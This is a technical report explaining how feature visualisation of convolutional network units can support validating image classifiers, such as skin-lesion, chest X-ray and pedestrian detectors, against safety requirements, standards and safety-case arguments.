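# Feature visualisation for convolutional networks and its use in validation against requirements

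## What a convolutional network learns and what validating it means

Feature visualisation is a group of techniques for showing in pictures what the parts of a trained image network respond to. Some techniques search a collection of photographs for the ones that a given part responds to most strongly. Others, which researchers have used since 2009, generate such images from scratch. The networks are mostly convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples to recognise things in images. Hospitals use them to read X-rays, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images.

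Engineers and auditors have a practical interest in such pictures because the pictures let them compare what the parts of a network respond to with what the application requires. In dermatology, for example, a network that classifies skin lesions should respond to the border of a lesion but not to a ruler that a doctor has laid beside it. Making this comparison requires knowing what a "part" of a network is and what it computes.

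### From pixels to a class score

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A convolution slides a much smaller grid of numbers, the filter or kernel, across that image. At each stop the computer multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and writes down the sum. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* gives an example with an image of six rows and eight columns, in which a white pixel has the value 1 and a black pixel the value 0. Every row is the same:

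1  1  0  0  0  0  1  1

The filter has only two numbers, 1 and −1, so each sum is a pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. Sliding the filter along the row gives:

0  1  0  0  0  −1  0

The result is 0 where two neighbours are equal, 1 where white changes to black, and −1 where black changes to white. The six rows of results form a grid called the feature map, which marks the vertical edges in the image. The filter does not detect horizontal edges, so if this image were turned on its side, every result would be 0.

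A convolutional layer also adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. After a ReLU, the row of results above becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0 0. The filter now responds only to edges that go from white to black, left to right, so the network would need another filter, with the numbers −1 and 1, to detect edges that go from black to white.

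A real layer applies dozens or hundreds of filters to the same input. Each filter produces its own feature map, called a channel. Each filter in the next layer takes all these channels as input, so it can combine a vertical edge with a horizontal one and respond to a corner. Because a single filter produces the whole channel, every position in the channel registers the same pattern at a different place in the image. The channel is therefore the usual *unit* of study, although some researchers examine a single position (a neuron) or a weighted mixture of channels (a direction). A unit's *activation* is the number or map of numbers it outputs for an image. Its *feature* is the pattern in the input that it responds to. A *concept* is a pattern that people have a name for, such as "ruler" or "ragged border".

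Units in deeper layers can respond to larger patterns. The receptive field of a position in a channel is the region of the image that can influence its value. With one layer of 2×2 filters that region holds four pixels; with a second such layer on top, it holds nine. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule. If the filters of successive layers have widths k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and move s₁, s₂, s₃ positions at each step (the stride), then the width of the receptive field is

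r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

After three layers of filters three pixels wide, all moving one position at a time, a unit's receptive field is 7 pixels wide. If the filters in the first two layers move two positions at a time, it is 15 pixels wide. For the final feature maps, Araujo and colleagues calculate widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, while the input images are normally only about 220 to 300 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the unit more, because more paths connect them to it. Even so, a unit late in a modern network can in principle respond to anything in the picture, including a ruler in the corner.

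The last layers condense the final feature maps and form a weighted sum for each class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, treats a score as the evidence for one class, and a probability as how likely that class is given the evidence for all the classes. A class's probability can therefore change while its score stays the same. If a network gives "malignant" a score of 2 and "benign" a score of 0, the probability of "malignant" is 88 per cent. If only the score for "benign" changes, dropping to −1, the probability of "malignant" rises to 95 per cent.

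### Features that nobody specified

Successive layers are usually described as responding to increasingly complex features. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a first layer that typically registers edges at particular orientations and places, a second that registers small arrangements of edges, a third that may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that respond to whole objects. Textures come somewhere in the middle. In GoogLeNet, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, *Feature Visualization* shows a mid-level unit that responds to dog fur (and to a spoon of similar colour and texture) and a later unit that responds to balls from several sports. The progression is a tendency with many exceptions. One unit in the same network responds to cats, foxes and the bodywork of cars, a mixture that no single concept covers.

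Engineers designed image filters by hand before machine learning took over, as the textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* notes, but training now sets the filters' values. *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this with the edge filter from above. The program starts with two random numbers and is given only the image and the desired feature map. In each round, it computes the squared error between its output and the desired one, then shifts both numbers slightly to reduce the error. After ten rounds, one run reached 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that a person would have chosen.

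Unlike in that exercise, nobody knows the right feature map in a real network. Training compares the class scores with the labels and adjusts the filters to reduce the error. Nobody programs the filters to detect a border or a ruler. If doctors tend to lay rulers beside the lesions that worry them, a unit that responds to rulers will reduce the error too, and nothing in training favours the border.

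Researchers call this shortcut learning, and a good test result can hide it because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same coincidence. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* gives the example of a text label added to medical images. The network scores well on images with the label and fails badly on images without it. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists documented cases, including networks that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, which the drains treat) and a study in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted the hip-fracture labels.

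Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested how well a network can do without the part of the image that should matter. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from the public collection PadChest and trained the same type of convolutional network on each of five versions: the whole image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangular box around the lungs, only the lungs, and only the box. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, networks tested on the same kind of image they were trained on reached between 0.85 and 0.93, including with the box removed. A simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the projection of the X-ray reached 0.72.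 For all five conditions in the study, the networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs.

Some of this may be legitimate. Effusion collects in the space around the lungs, so fluid can remain visible outside the mask, and cutting out the lungs also disturbs the features along their edges. The overall pattern is still hard to reconcile with a network that diagnoses lung disease from the lungs, and the AUC on whole images would not have revealed it. The same test on a set of eye photographs gave results much closer to what a doctor would hope for. Clinicians examine the optic disc for glaucoma, and the AUC for the disease was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with it removed.

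Removing suspicious clues one by one is unreliable, because a network may use others that the team has not thought to test for. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, found that networks could "predict" from knee X-rays whether a patient drinks beer, using differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The team had only marginal success in eliminating these influences, because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. They could even learn to predict the year the X-ray was taken.

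### Feature visualisation and attribution

Masking the lungs shows that something outside them matters, but not what it is. Researchers have two families of methods for finding out. Feature visualisation, as *Feature Visualization* defines it, shows what a network or part of it responds to in general. Attribution shows which part of a particular example is responsible for the network activating as it did, usually as a heat map over the image.

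Suppose a network has classified a photographed mole as malignant. An attribution map may show that the pixels along the mole's edge account for most of the score. The map does not show whether the network responded to the raggedness of the edge, an abrupt change in colour or a hair lying across it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that attribution traces a model under specific stimuli but does not reveal what its internal features are.

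Feature visualisation has the opposite gap. It may leave little doubt that a unit responds to ruler markings, yet that unit may have had no influence on the diagnosis of this mole, or of any mole. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces how the field came to see this. Early studies found individual units that respond to recognisable objects, but later experiments found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how narrowly it responds to one thing, poorly predicts its importance for the task. Experiments that intervened on the units did confirm a functional role for some of them. An auditor who finds a ruler unit therefore has good reason to investigate, but still has to measure whether the decision depends on it.

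"Feature visualization" had a broader meaning in older papers. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) applies the term to methods that cover parts of an image with a grey square and record how the activations change, and to methods that trace an activation back through the layers to the pixels. Both now count as attribution. Only what the paper calls input reconstruction, which includes generating an image that maximally activates a unit, comes close to the present meaning.

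### Verification and validation

Verification means checking a system against its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system and its requirements serve the intended use. This includes finding missing requirements. A network that meets its specification can still fail validation if the specification left out something important to that use.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) places verification between training and deployment, to provide evidence that the trained component meets its requirements. The survey observes that developers often treat this stage lightly in non-critical applications, but that it is essential where safety is at stake. Some requirements are easy to verify, such as "The network shall reach an AUC of 0.85 for effusion", which is clear and can be checked on a test set. However, the networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on images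 without lungs would have met this requirement.

An early proposal to use visualisation for validation came from automotive engineering. In *Validation of machine learning algorithms through visualization methods*, a contribution to a congress in Baden-Baden, Gallitz, Botsch and colleagues (2018) argued that anyone who wants to validate a trained model must be able to interpret its internal processes as well as its outputs. They presented two ways to do this. One is to project the high-dimensional data that the model uses onto a few dimensions, so that people can see which inputs lie close together. The other is to inspect the activations throughout the network and the features it has learned, which, they noted, takes engineering knowledge. They claimed only interpretability "to a certain extent", and offered an intuition of how validation might work, along with next steps for research. Engineering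 knowledge is still needed, because somebody has to know what a driving network should respond to before a picture of its features can count as evidence for or against it.

Two years later Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems*, classed feature visualisation as a validation method, a qualitative analysis for finding missing requirements. They started from the view that the methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, are not sufficient for systems based on machine learning. They sorted the available methods by phase of the development life cycle, and recorded how mature each one is and which types of machine learning it applies to. On this view, the engineer looks at what the network has learned and asks whether the requirements should have ruled out or demanded any of it but did not, rather than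 checking the images against a list. People have to judge the findings, which are not guaranteed to be complete. Schwalbe and Schels named "model introspection with provable guarantees" among the open challenges.

Engineers also use "validation against requirements" more loosely, to mean comparing the network's units with a list, drawn up beforehand, of features that the domain requires and features that it forbids. Strictly speaking this is verification, since the requirements come first. This report covers both uses, which are difficult to keep apart in practice. For example, a team may search a skin-lesion network for units that respond to ragged borders, which its specification requires, and find a unit that responds to ruler markings, which the specification does not mention. Once the team has added a requirement about rulers, it can check the next version of the network against it.

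## Turning a requirement into features to expect and features to rule out

A specification for a driving system might contain the sentence "Always detect pedestrians." This sentence describes the system's output and mentions no features, so a visualisation of a unit can't confirm or contradict it. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes this as a semantic gap between requirements, which people write in everyday language, and the network, which works on raw pixels.

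Somebody therefore has to add what people know about pedestrians. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022), a doctoral thesis on networks for cars, gives the example that body parts indicate a pedestrian and street lights do not. An engineer can look for legs and street lights in a unit's feature visualisations. How much the engineer can conclude from them depends on the form of the requirement.

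### Five forms of requirement

A *presence requirement* states that the network must represent a certain concept. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) gives the example of a classifier for speed-limit signs, which must be able to detect digits and tell them apart. If an engineer finds a unit whose pictures consistently show the digit 3, the requirement has good support. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the network lacks the concept, because the network may represent the digit through a combination of units whose individual pictures don't look like a 3. Schwalbe similarly warns that when researchers train a small detector to find a concept in a layer's activations, poor performance is evidence that the concept is missing only if the detector's training converges reliably.

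An *exclusion requirement* states that a concept must not influence the decision. In an example from Schwalbe and Schels, the colour of a pedestrian's clothing should make no difference to detection. A unit that responds to red coats does not by itself break the requirement, and a unit for a forbidden concept can even be useful. Street lights are tall, thin and upright, so a network may need to recognise them to avoid mistaking them for people. The requirement should therefore specify the forbidden effect, for example that adding a street light to a scene must not raise the pedestrian score.

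A *reliance requirement* states that a concept must influence the decision. For example, a network should detect pedestrians at least partly because it detects heads, arms and legs. This is stricter than a presence requirement, since a network can represent legs without using them in its decision. Feature visualisations only identify the units to test. The engineer then has to change those units' activations, or the legs in the image, and measure the effect on the pedestrian score.

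A *relation requirement* links two concepts, as in Schwalbe's example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A simple version checks that the network finds a person at every pixel where it finds an eye. Because a face on a poster is not an obstacle, Schwalbe uses a logic with degrees of truth to represent "usually". The direction of the rule also matters. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign from the rule that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign. Separate pictures of an eye unit and a person unit cannot confirm a relation requirement, because it concerns how both units respond to the same image.

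Finally, an *invariance requirement* states that a response must persist under a specified change, such as a change in lighting or distance. Schwalbe tested whether networks represent body parts in the same way for people nearby and far away. She trained separate detectors on people of different apparent sizes and compared the directions that the detectors learned in the layer. The directions for near and far people differed most, but were still very similar. Pictures can raise a first doubt about invariance. If every dataset example for a leg unit shows a daytime scene, the unit may fail at night, or the dataset may contain few night scenes. Comparing the unit's response to the same scene by day and by night would settle which explanation is correct.

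### A pedestrian requirement worked through

Schwalbe's guiding example is a pedestrian detector that can trigger a car's emergency brake. If it misses somebody, the car may hit them. If it reports somebody who is not there, the driver behind may run into the braking car. Suppose the specification for such a detector contains this sentence:

"The detector shall recognise pedestrians up to 50 metres away by their bodies, whatever they are wearing, by day and by night."

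Before anyone looks at a unit, the team has to define the terms in the requirement. It must decide whether a person in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and how much of a person's body a parked car may hide before a missed detection is excusable.

The team next draws up the concept lists. Schwalbe and Schels suggest taking concepts from the catalogue of objects used by a program that generates artificial traffic scenes, and from the concepts that networks for similar tasks have turned out to use. They derive rules from physical plausibility ("pedestrians usually don't fly"), from hierarchy (children and adults are both pedestrians) and from safety limits. The team might then list head, eye, arm, hand, leg and foot as valid concepts, and clothing colour, street lights and bus stops as spurious ones.

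Zebra crossings are harder to classify as features to expect or rule out. People walk on them and careful drivers watch them, but a detector that depends on a crossing will miss someone who steps out between parked cars. The team could list crossings as spurious and require the detector to still find a person when the crossing under them is removed from the image.

The team then needs test images, called probe images, to check each entry. The most informative are pairs that differ in one respect, such as the same person in a red coat and in a grey one. The examined part of each image must also contain whatever distinguishes the concept from similar ones. In an experiment with German traffic signs, Schwalbe and Schels had to examine a window of activations large enough to cover a whole digit, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look alike. To avoid much of the work of labelling body parts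 by hand, Schwalbe used a program that estimated their areas from skeleton labels in a public photograph collection.

A plan for the pedestrian detector might look like this. The thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Form | Requirement | What to look for in the pictures | Probe images | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The network represents legs | A unit that responds to legs | Street scenes with labelled legs | Overlap between response and label of at least 0.3 |
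| Exclusion | Clothing colour does not affect detection | Units that respond to a garment of one colour | The same people in recoloured clothes | Detection changes in at most 1% of pairs |
| Reliance | Body parts support detection | Units for heads, arms and legs | Pedestrians, with these units switched on and off | The score falls further than after switching off random units, in at least 95% of images |
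| Relation | An eye belongs to an obstacle | A unit that responds to eyes | Faces of people and animals | At least 95% of eye responses lie inside a detected obstacle |
| Invariance | The leg unit works by night | Night scenes among the dataset examples | The same scenes by day and by night | The activation falls by at most 10% on average |

Whether a feature meets a threshold for presence depends heavily on how the team measures presence. Schwalbe scored the overlap between the area where a detector finds a body part and the labelled area, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In a network trained on artificial street scenes, legs scored 0.42 and noses 0.28 in a late layer, but 0.12 and 0.08 in an early one. With a threshold of 0.3, legs would pass and noses would fail in the late layer, and both would fail in the early one. How the team trains the detector can matter even more.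 For the digit 3 in a single traffic-sign classifier, Schwalbe and Schels measured average overlaps between 0.01 and 0.47, depending on how they trained the detector. The requirement therefore has to specify the layer, the images and the method along with the threshold.

The number of probe images limits how strict a threshold a team can verify. If detection changes in none of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. When no pair shows a change, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 pairs with no change.

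Someone also has to decide whether a picture shows a leg. Schwalbe and Schels define a sensible internal structure as one that is beneficial or necessary for the intended function "according to expert judgment". The plan should name the expert, preferably someone who did not train the network. The expert should write down what would count against the requirement before seeing any pictures, because otherwise it is too easy to call a blurred vertical stripe a leg.

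### Drafting requirements with language models

Even a carefully worded requirement can have several readings, and an engineer who has one in mind may not notice the others. Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center propose using large language models to list the possible readings. Their component for this task, REACT, starts from requirements in ordinary English. In their example, an experimental rover on a designated path "shall continue to move" and complete the segment by reaching a traffic cone. This could mean that the rover may never pause, or that it may stop for an obstacle as long as it eventually reaches the cone.

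The language model writes out each reading in restricted English, which has a fixed grammar that allows only one interpretation. REACT then works out where the candidates differ and presents the differences as concrete scenarios. For the rover, one scenario might be a run in which it pauses and then carries on. The engineer accepts or rejects the scenario, which eliminates the candidates that conflict with the answer. When only one reading remains, REACT translates it into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The core of the rover requirement could take this form:

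G (on_path → F cone_encounter)

G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step", so the formula means that whenever the rover is on the path, it eventually meets the cone. Mavridou and colleagues also want REACT to find contradictions between requirements before anyone has built the system, and to generate test cases that engineers can trace to individual requirements.

The paper is a research proposal and does not report how often the language model overlooks a reading. An engineer can choose only from the readings it lists. REACT would help work on features by forcing an early decision about words such as "pedestrian" and by producing a vocabulary of concepts, such as the path and the cone, that a companion component called SemaLens could then search for in images. But REACT starts from a requirement, so if nobody has thought of street lights, its formulas are unlikely to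 include them.

### Units that match neither list

Lists of valid and spurious concepts are never complete. Dankworth and colleagues note that a team may not know all the necessary concepts when it trains a network, because the specification has gaps or because someone later moves the network to a new domain. Networks also exploit regularities that few people would think to list, as in the knee X-ray example, and some units respond to mixtures that have no name.

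In a layer with 512 channels, a team might find 40 that match a valid concept, 5 that match a spurious one and 467 that match neither. Inspecting all 467 with equal care would take too long, so it makes sense to measure their influence on the decision first. The team can record the channels with almost no influence, along with the images used to measure it, since those channels may matter more on other images.

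The reviewer then examines the pictures of the influential units and tries to name what they show. If a unit responds to pushchairs, for example, the team could accept a pushchair as supporting evidence for a pedestrian but add a requirement that the detector must find the same adult without one, which is validation in the strict sense.

Some influential units will still have no name. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set, may separate a unit's mixed responses into parts people can recognise. If that fails, the team can remove the unit and retrain the network, restrict the conditions in which the detector may operate, or record the unit as an open risk. The audit should state how much of the network's score the named units account for, because a reader could otherwise mistake a list of 45 well-understood units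 for a description of the whole layer.

### What the standards and the law require

Carmakers work with three main documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262:2018 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well those people can control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development has to be.

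ISO 21448:2022 deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the intended function is not good enough for the situation. A detector that depends on zebra crossings falls under this standard, since its hardware and software work as designed. Manufacturers must look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios. An unexpected unit can help them find such conditions.

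The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends the other two to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Manufacturers instead have to build a safety argument for each project. The document concentrates on machine learning, but ISO notes that it does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

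*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for deriving requirements: functional requirements, safety requirements assigned to the AI system, the definition of the input space, the safety properties of AI, safety analyses, and weaknesses found during operation. Because the list includes weaknesses found during operation, a team has a formal reason to revisit its concept lists after the cars are on the road.

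As for explanations, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, searched the three ISO documents and AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine learning. They found that such documents describe outcomes without prescribing methods. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property, and the document lists some analysis techniques, including causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis. None of the clauses the paper cites mentions feature visualisation.

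They turned their findings into 19 criteria and checked whether the output of six types of explanation could satisfy them in principle. Grad-CAM, an attribution method, failed 14 of the 19. A structural causal model, which maps causes to effects and estimates their strength, failed none. Feature visualisation was not among the six, but like Grad-CAM it would fail some of the criteria. To identify hazards, for example, an explanation has to contain a directed chain from cause to effect and a numerical effect size, and a picture of a unit contains neither.

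Priyadershi and colleagues did the scoring themselves, and they acknowledge that these results depend on a strict reading of the word "causal". A high score also doesn't guarantee correct content. When they fitted a causal model to data from 1,996 driving clips, it detected only three of the seven types of image disturbance they had introduced. Feature visualisation is well suited to helping find possible causes and decide which to investigate first, and they accept that a method can do this even if it fails the criteria.

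In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules. Its main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. EASA's contents list for the paper includes a section on explainability for development and for analysis after operations. EASA proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In November 2025, it also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

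In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context but names no technique for providing it. The agency also concedes that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down step by step, as they do for conventional systems.

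Applicants still have to test against requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) quotes an objective for "requirements-based verification" of the trained model once it is part of the larger component. The paper proposes dividing the range of inputs into finite steps and checking the network's output for every combination. This is not feasible for images, because even a 48-by-48-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more than 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. Engineers who test a vision network therefore have to select images, and they can base their selection on lists of valid and spurious concepts.

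The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European standards that should turn the legal requirements into working procedures are still being prepared.

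The Act's requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Organisations that use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, but the Act does not specify how and does not mention feature visualisation. Cars and aircraft remain largely under their own safety laws, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws. EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to these requirements.

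### The place of this evidence in a safety case

Because the choice of method is open, a manufacturer has to justify in its safety case why its evidence includes pictures of units. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. For example, a claim might be that the detector relies on body parts. The evidence would be pictures of the leg units and measurements of their influence, and the argument would explain why these justify the claim.

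Lee and colleagues count mechanistic evidence, which concerns a model's inner workings, as one kind of evidence alongside test results, expert judgement, formal methods and others. In their view, a safety argument cannot rest entirely on understanding the components, because nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms.

Schwalbe and Schels drew up a template for the part of a safety case that concerns a neural network. They used goal structuring notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches into the claims and evidence that support it. In simplified form, the template looks like this:

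- The system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - The team developed it according to the standard.
  - Safeguards prevent, detect or mitigate the remaining faults.
  - Systematic faults in the network are unlikely.
    - The network performs safely on a representative test set.
    - The network is robust against relevant disturbances.
    - The network uses the correct concepts and relations.
      - It uses the essential concepts. *(Evidence: feature visualisation, attribution, concept analysis)*
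      - It applies sensible reasoning. *(Evidence: extracted rules, enforced rules, formal verification)*

Feature visualisation thus supports one claim near the bottom of the tree. Schwalbe and Schels saw a lack of quantitative methods for this part of the argument, so they proposed concept analysis, which measures how well a layer represents a given concept.

The claim is about the concepts that the network *uses*, so a team that cites a picture of a leg unit to support it should also cite a measurement of the unit's influence. The template also lacks a separate claim about forbidden concepts. One could read "correct concepts" as excluding them, but a team with a list of spurious concepts would do better to add an explicit claim, for example that no concept on the list changes the decision by more than the agreed threshold. The team should record next to that claim how many influential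 units nobody has been able to name.

Feature visualisations of units cannot replace evidence for the related claims about testing and robustness, because a detector may respond to heads and legs as specified and still miss a pedestrian in fog.

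## Collecting the real images that excite a unit

An engineer can start comparing a unit with the concept lists by searching existing photographs for images, or crops of them, that excite the unit strongly. Researchers call these dataset examples. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) built an auditing system on such examples in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They preferred real images because generated ones often look unlike anything in the training data.

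### From a dataset to a set of crops

The engineer first chooses a layer and decides what counts as a unit, normally one channel. Late layers are better for finding units that respond to heads or rulers, and early layers for finding ones that respond to edges and colours. The network should be fully trained. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) followed individual channels through training and found that the early layers settled within a few passes over the data, but features in the late layers developed only after 40 to 50 passes. The team has to collect new examples whenever it retrains the network.

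The procedure then has five steps:

1. Run every image in the dataset through the network and record each channel's activation map.
2. Reduce each map to a single number, such as its highest value.
3. For each channel, rank the images by that number and keep the top *m*.
4. Crop these images to the region that caused the activation.
5. Draw further images from the middle and the bottom of the ranking.

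One pass over the data yields examples for every channel. With 512 channels and an *m* of 30, the team has 15,360 crops to review, which is one reason to measure the channels' influence first.

Units look more selective than they are if the engineer views only the images that excite them most. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, so the top 30 make up only 0.06 per cent of it. If a ruler appears in all 30 top images for a unit in a skin-lesion network, the unit may still respond at half strength to hairs or to the edge of a plaster. To check, the engineer can divide the range of activations into ten bands and draw 20 random images from each. Moderate activations are usually much more common than extreme ones, so they may affect the network's decisions more overall.

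The lowest-ranked images are useful too, because any rulers in them are ones the unit fails to detect. The engineer needs the unit's values from before the ReLU to rank these images, because many of the values are tied at zero after it.

### Choices that change the examples

The way a map is reduced to one number can reverse the ranking of images. Suppose a map has 7 × 7 positions. In one image, a small ruler produces an activation of 9.8 at a single position and 0 everywhere else, so the maximum is 9.8 and the mean is 0.2. In another image, a faint skin texture produces an activation of 1 at all 49 positions, so the maximum and the mean are both 1. The ruler image therefore ranks first by maximum but second by mean.

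Ranking images by a channel's maximum activation is better for finding small objects, but a single odd pixel pattern can push an image to the top. Ranking by the mean favours patterns that cover a large area. In the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet, the mean has the advantage that the network uses it to compute the class scores. Computing both rankings together takes almost no extra work, so a team can keep both.

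Zeiler and Fergus showed *m* = 9 examples per channel. Dreyer and colleagues needed more because they use a vision-language model to turn each example into a list of numbers, then average the lists. In their ImageNet experiments, this average had settled by 30 examples. Even when the average has settled, the examples can miss a less common second concept. If 5 per cent of the images that strongly excite a unit show something else, a random 30 will miss it about 21 per cent of the time, and a random nine about 63 per cent. In a small medical collection, 30 may be too many. With 500 images, the top 30 are 6 per cent of the whole and may include some that barely excite the unit.

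Each choice of dataset also has drawbacks. Training images can show where a feature came from. If all the top examples for a ruler unit come from one clinic, the team knows which photographs to replace or crop. However, the network may have memorised some of its training images, and its responses to those may not be typical. Test images avoid this problem but usually contain the same coincidences as the training images. Images from the hospital or roads where the network will be used are the best guide to its behaviour there, but they often lack labels and may be hard to obtain for privacy reasons. Any of these datasets may contain near-duplicates, such as thirty video frames of the same pedestrian, so it makes sense to keep only one image per patient or per drive.

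### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Each image can first be cropped to the unit's receptive field, but this field is much smaller than the image only in early layers. SemanticLens therefore scores the pixels with an attribution method, concept relevance propagation, and crops away the parts of the image that score below 1 per cent of the highest score.

An older solution is to run the network backwards. Zeiler and Fergus's *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet, reuses the trained network's filters and needs no training of its own. It keeps one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and repeats three operations at each layer until it reaches the pixels.

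*Unpooling* reverses max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the highest value in each small region. Suppose a region contains the values 3, 7, 1 and 2. On the forward pass the network keeps the 7, and the program records its position, which Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. On the way back, the program puts the returning value in that position and zeros in the other three.

*Rectification* replaces negative values with zero. The activations that the program must reconstruct are outputs of a ReLU, so they cannot be negative.

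*Filtering* applies each filter in reverse. Every value in the feature map stamps a copy of the filter, multiplied by that value, onto the layer below, and the program adds up the copies where they overlap. The edge filter from the start of this report, with the numbers 1 and −1, had an activation of 1 at the second position of the row 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. Stamping the filter there gives:

0  1  −1  0  0  0  0  0

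This marks a bright pixel followed by a dark one, exactly where the edge is.

For a unit in a deep layer, the result resembles a small piece of the original photograph, and the structures that contributed most stand out. Zeiler and Fergus printed these projections next to the crops. The crops for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background. Someone who had seen only the crops might have named the channel after the foreground objects.

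*Guided backpropagation* came a year later. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without pooling layers, which therefore had no switches to record. For its higher layers the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They combined it with ordinary backpropagation, which computes the gradient, that is, how much the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. The three methods differ in what they do at a ReLU, as this example with four neurons shows:

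| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU on the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Value arriving on the way back | 5 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Backpropagation passes on | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The deconvnet passes on | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Backpropagation blocks a value if the forward input was negative, and the deconvnet blocks it if the value itself is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. A negative value in the backward pass belongs to a neuron that lowers the activation of the unit under study, so a guided map shows only what supports the unit. If rulers suppress the unit, for example, the map will not show it.

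The pictures are attractive. When Grün and colleagues compared several methods on the network VGG-16, they found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest ones.

### How little the maps can depend on training

Sharpness turned out to be a poor guide to how much a map reveals about the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that the method uses both the chosen neuron and information recorded on the forward pass, such as the switches. They held the recorded information fixed and replaced the most active neuron with another one, or with a random mixture of all of them. The picture barely changed, particularly in deep layers. It still appeared to describe the neuron because they had selected a photograph that excites it.

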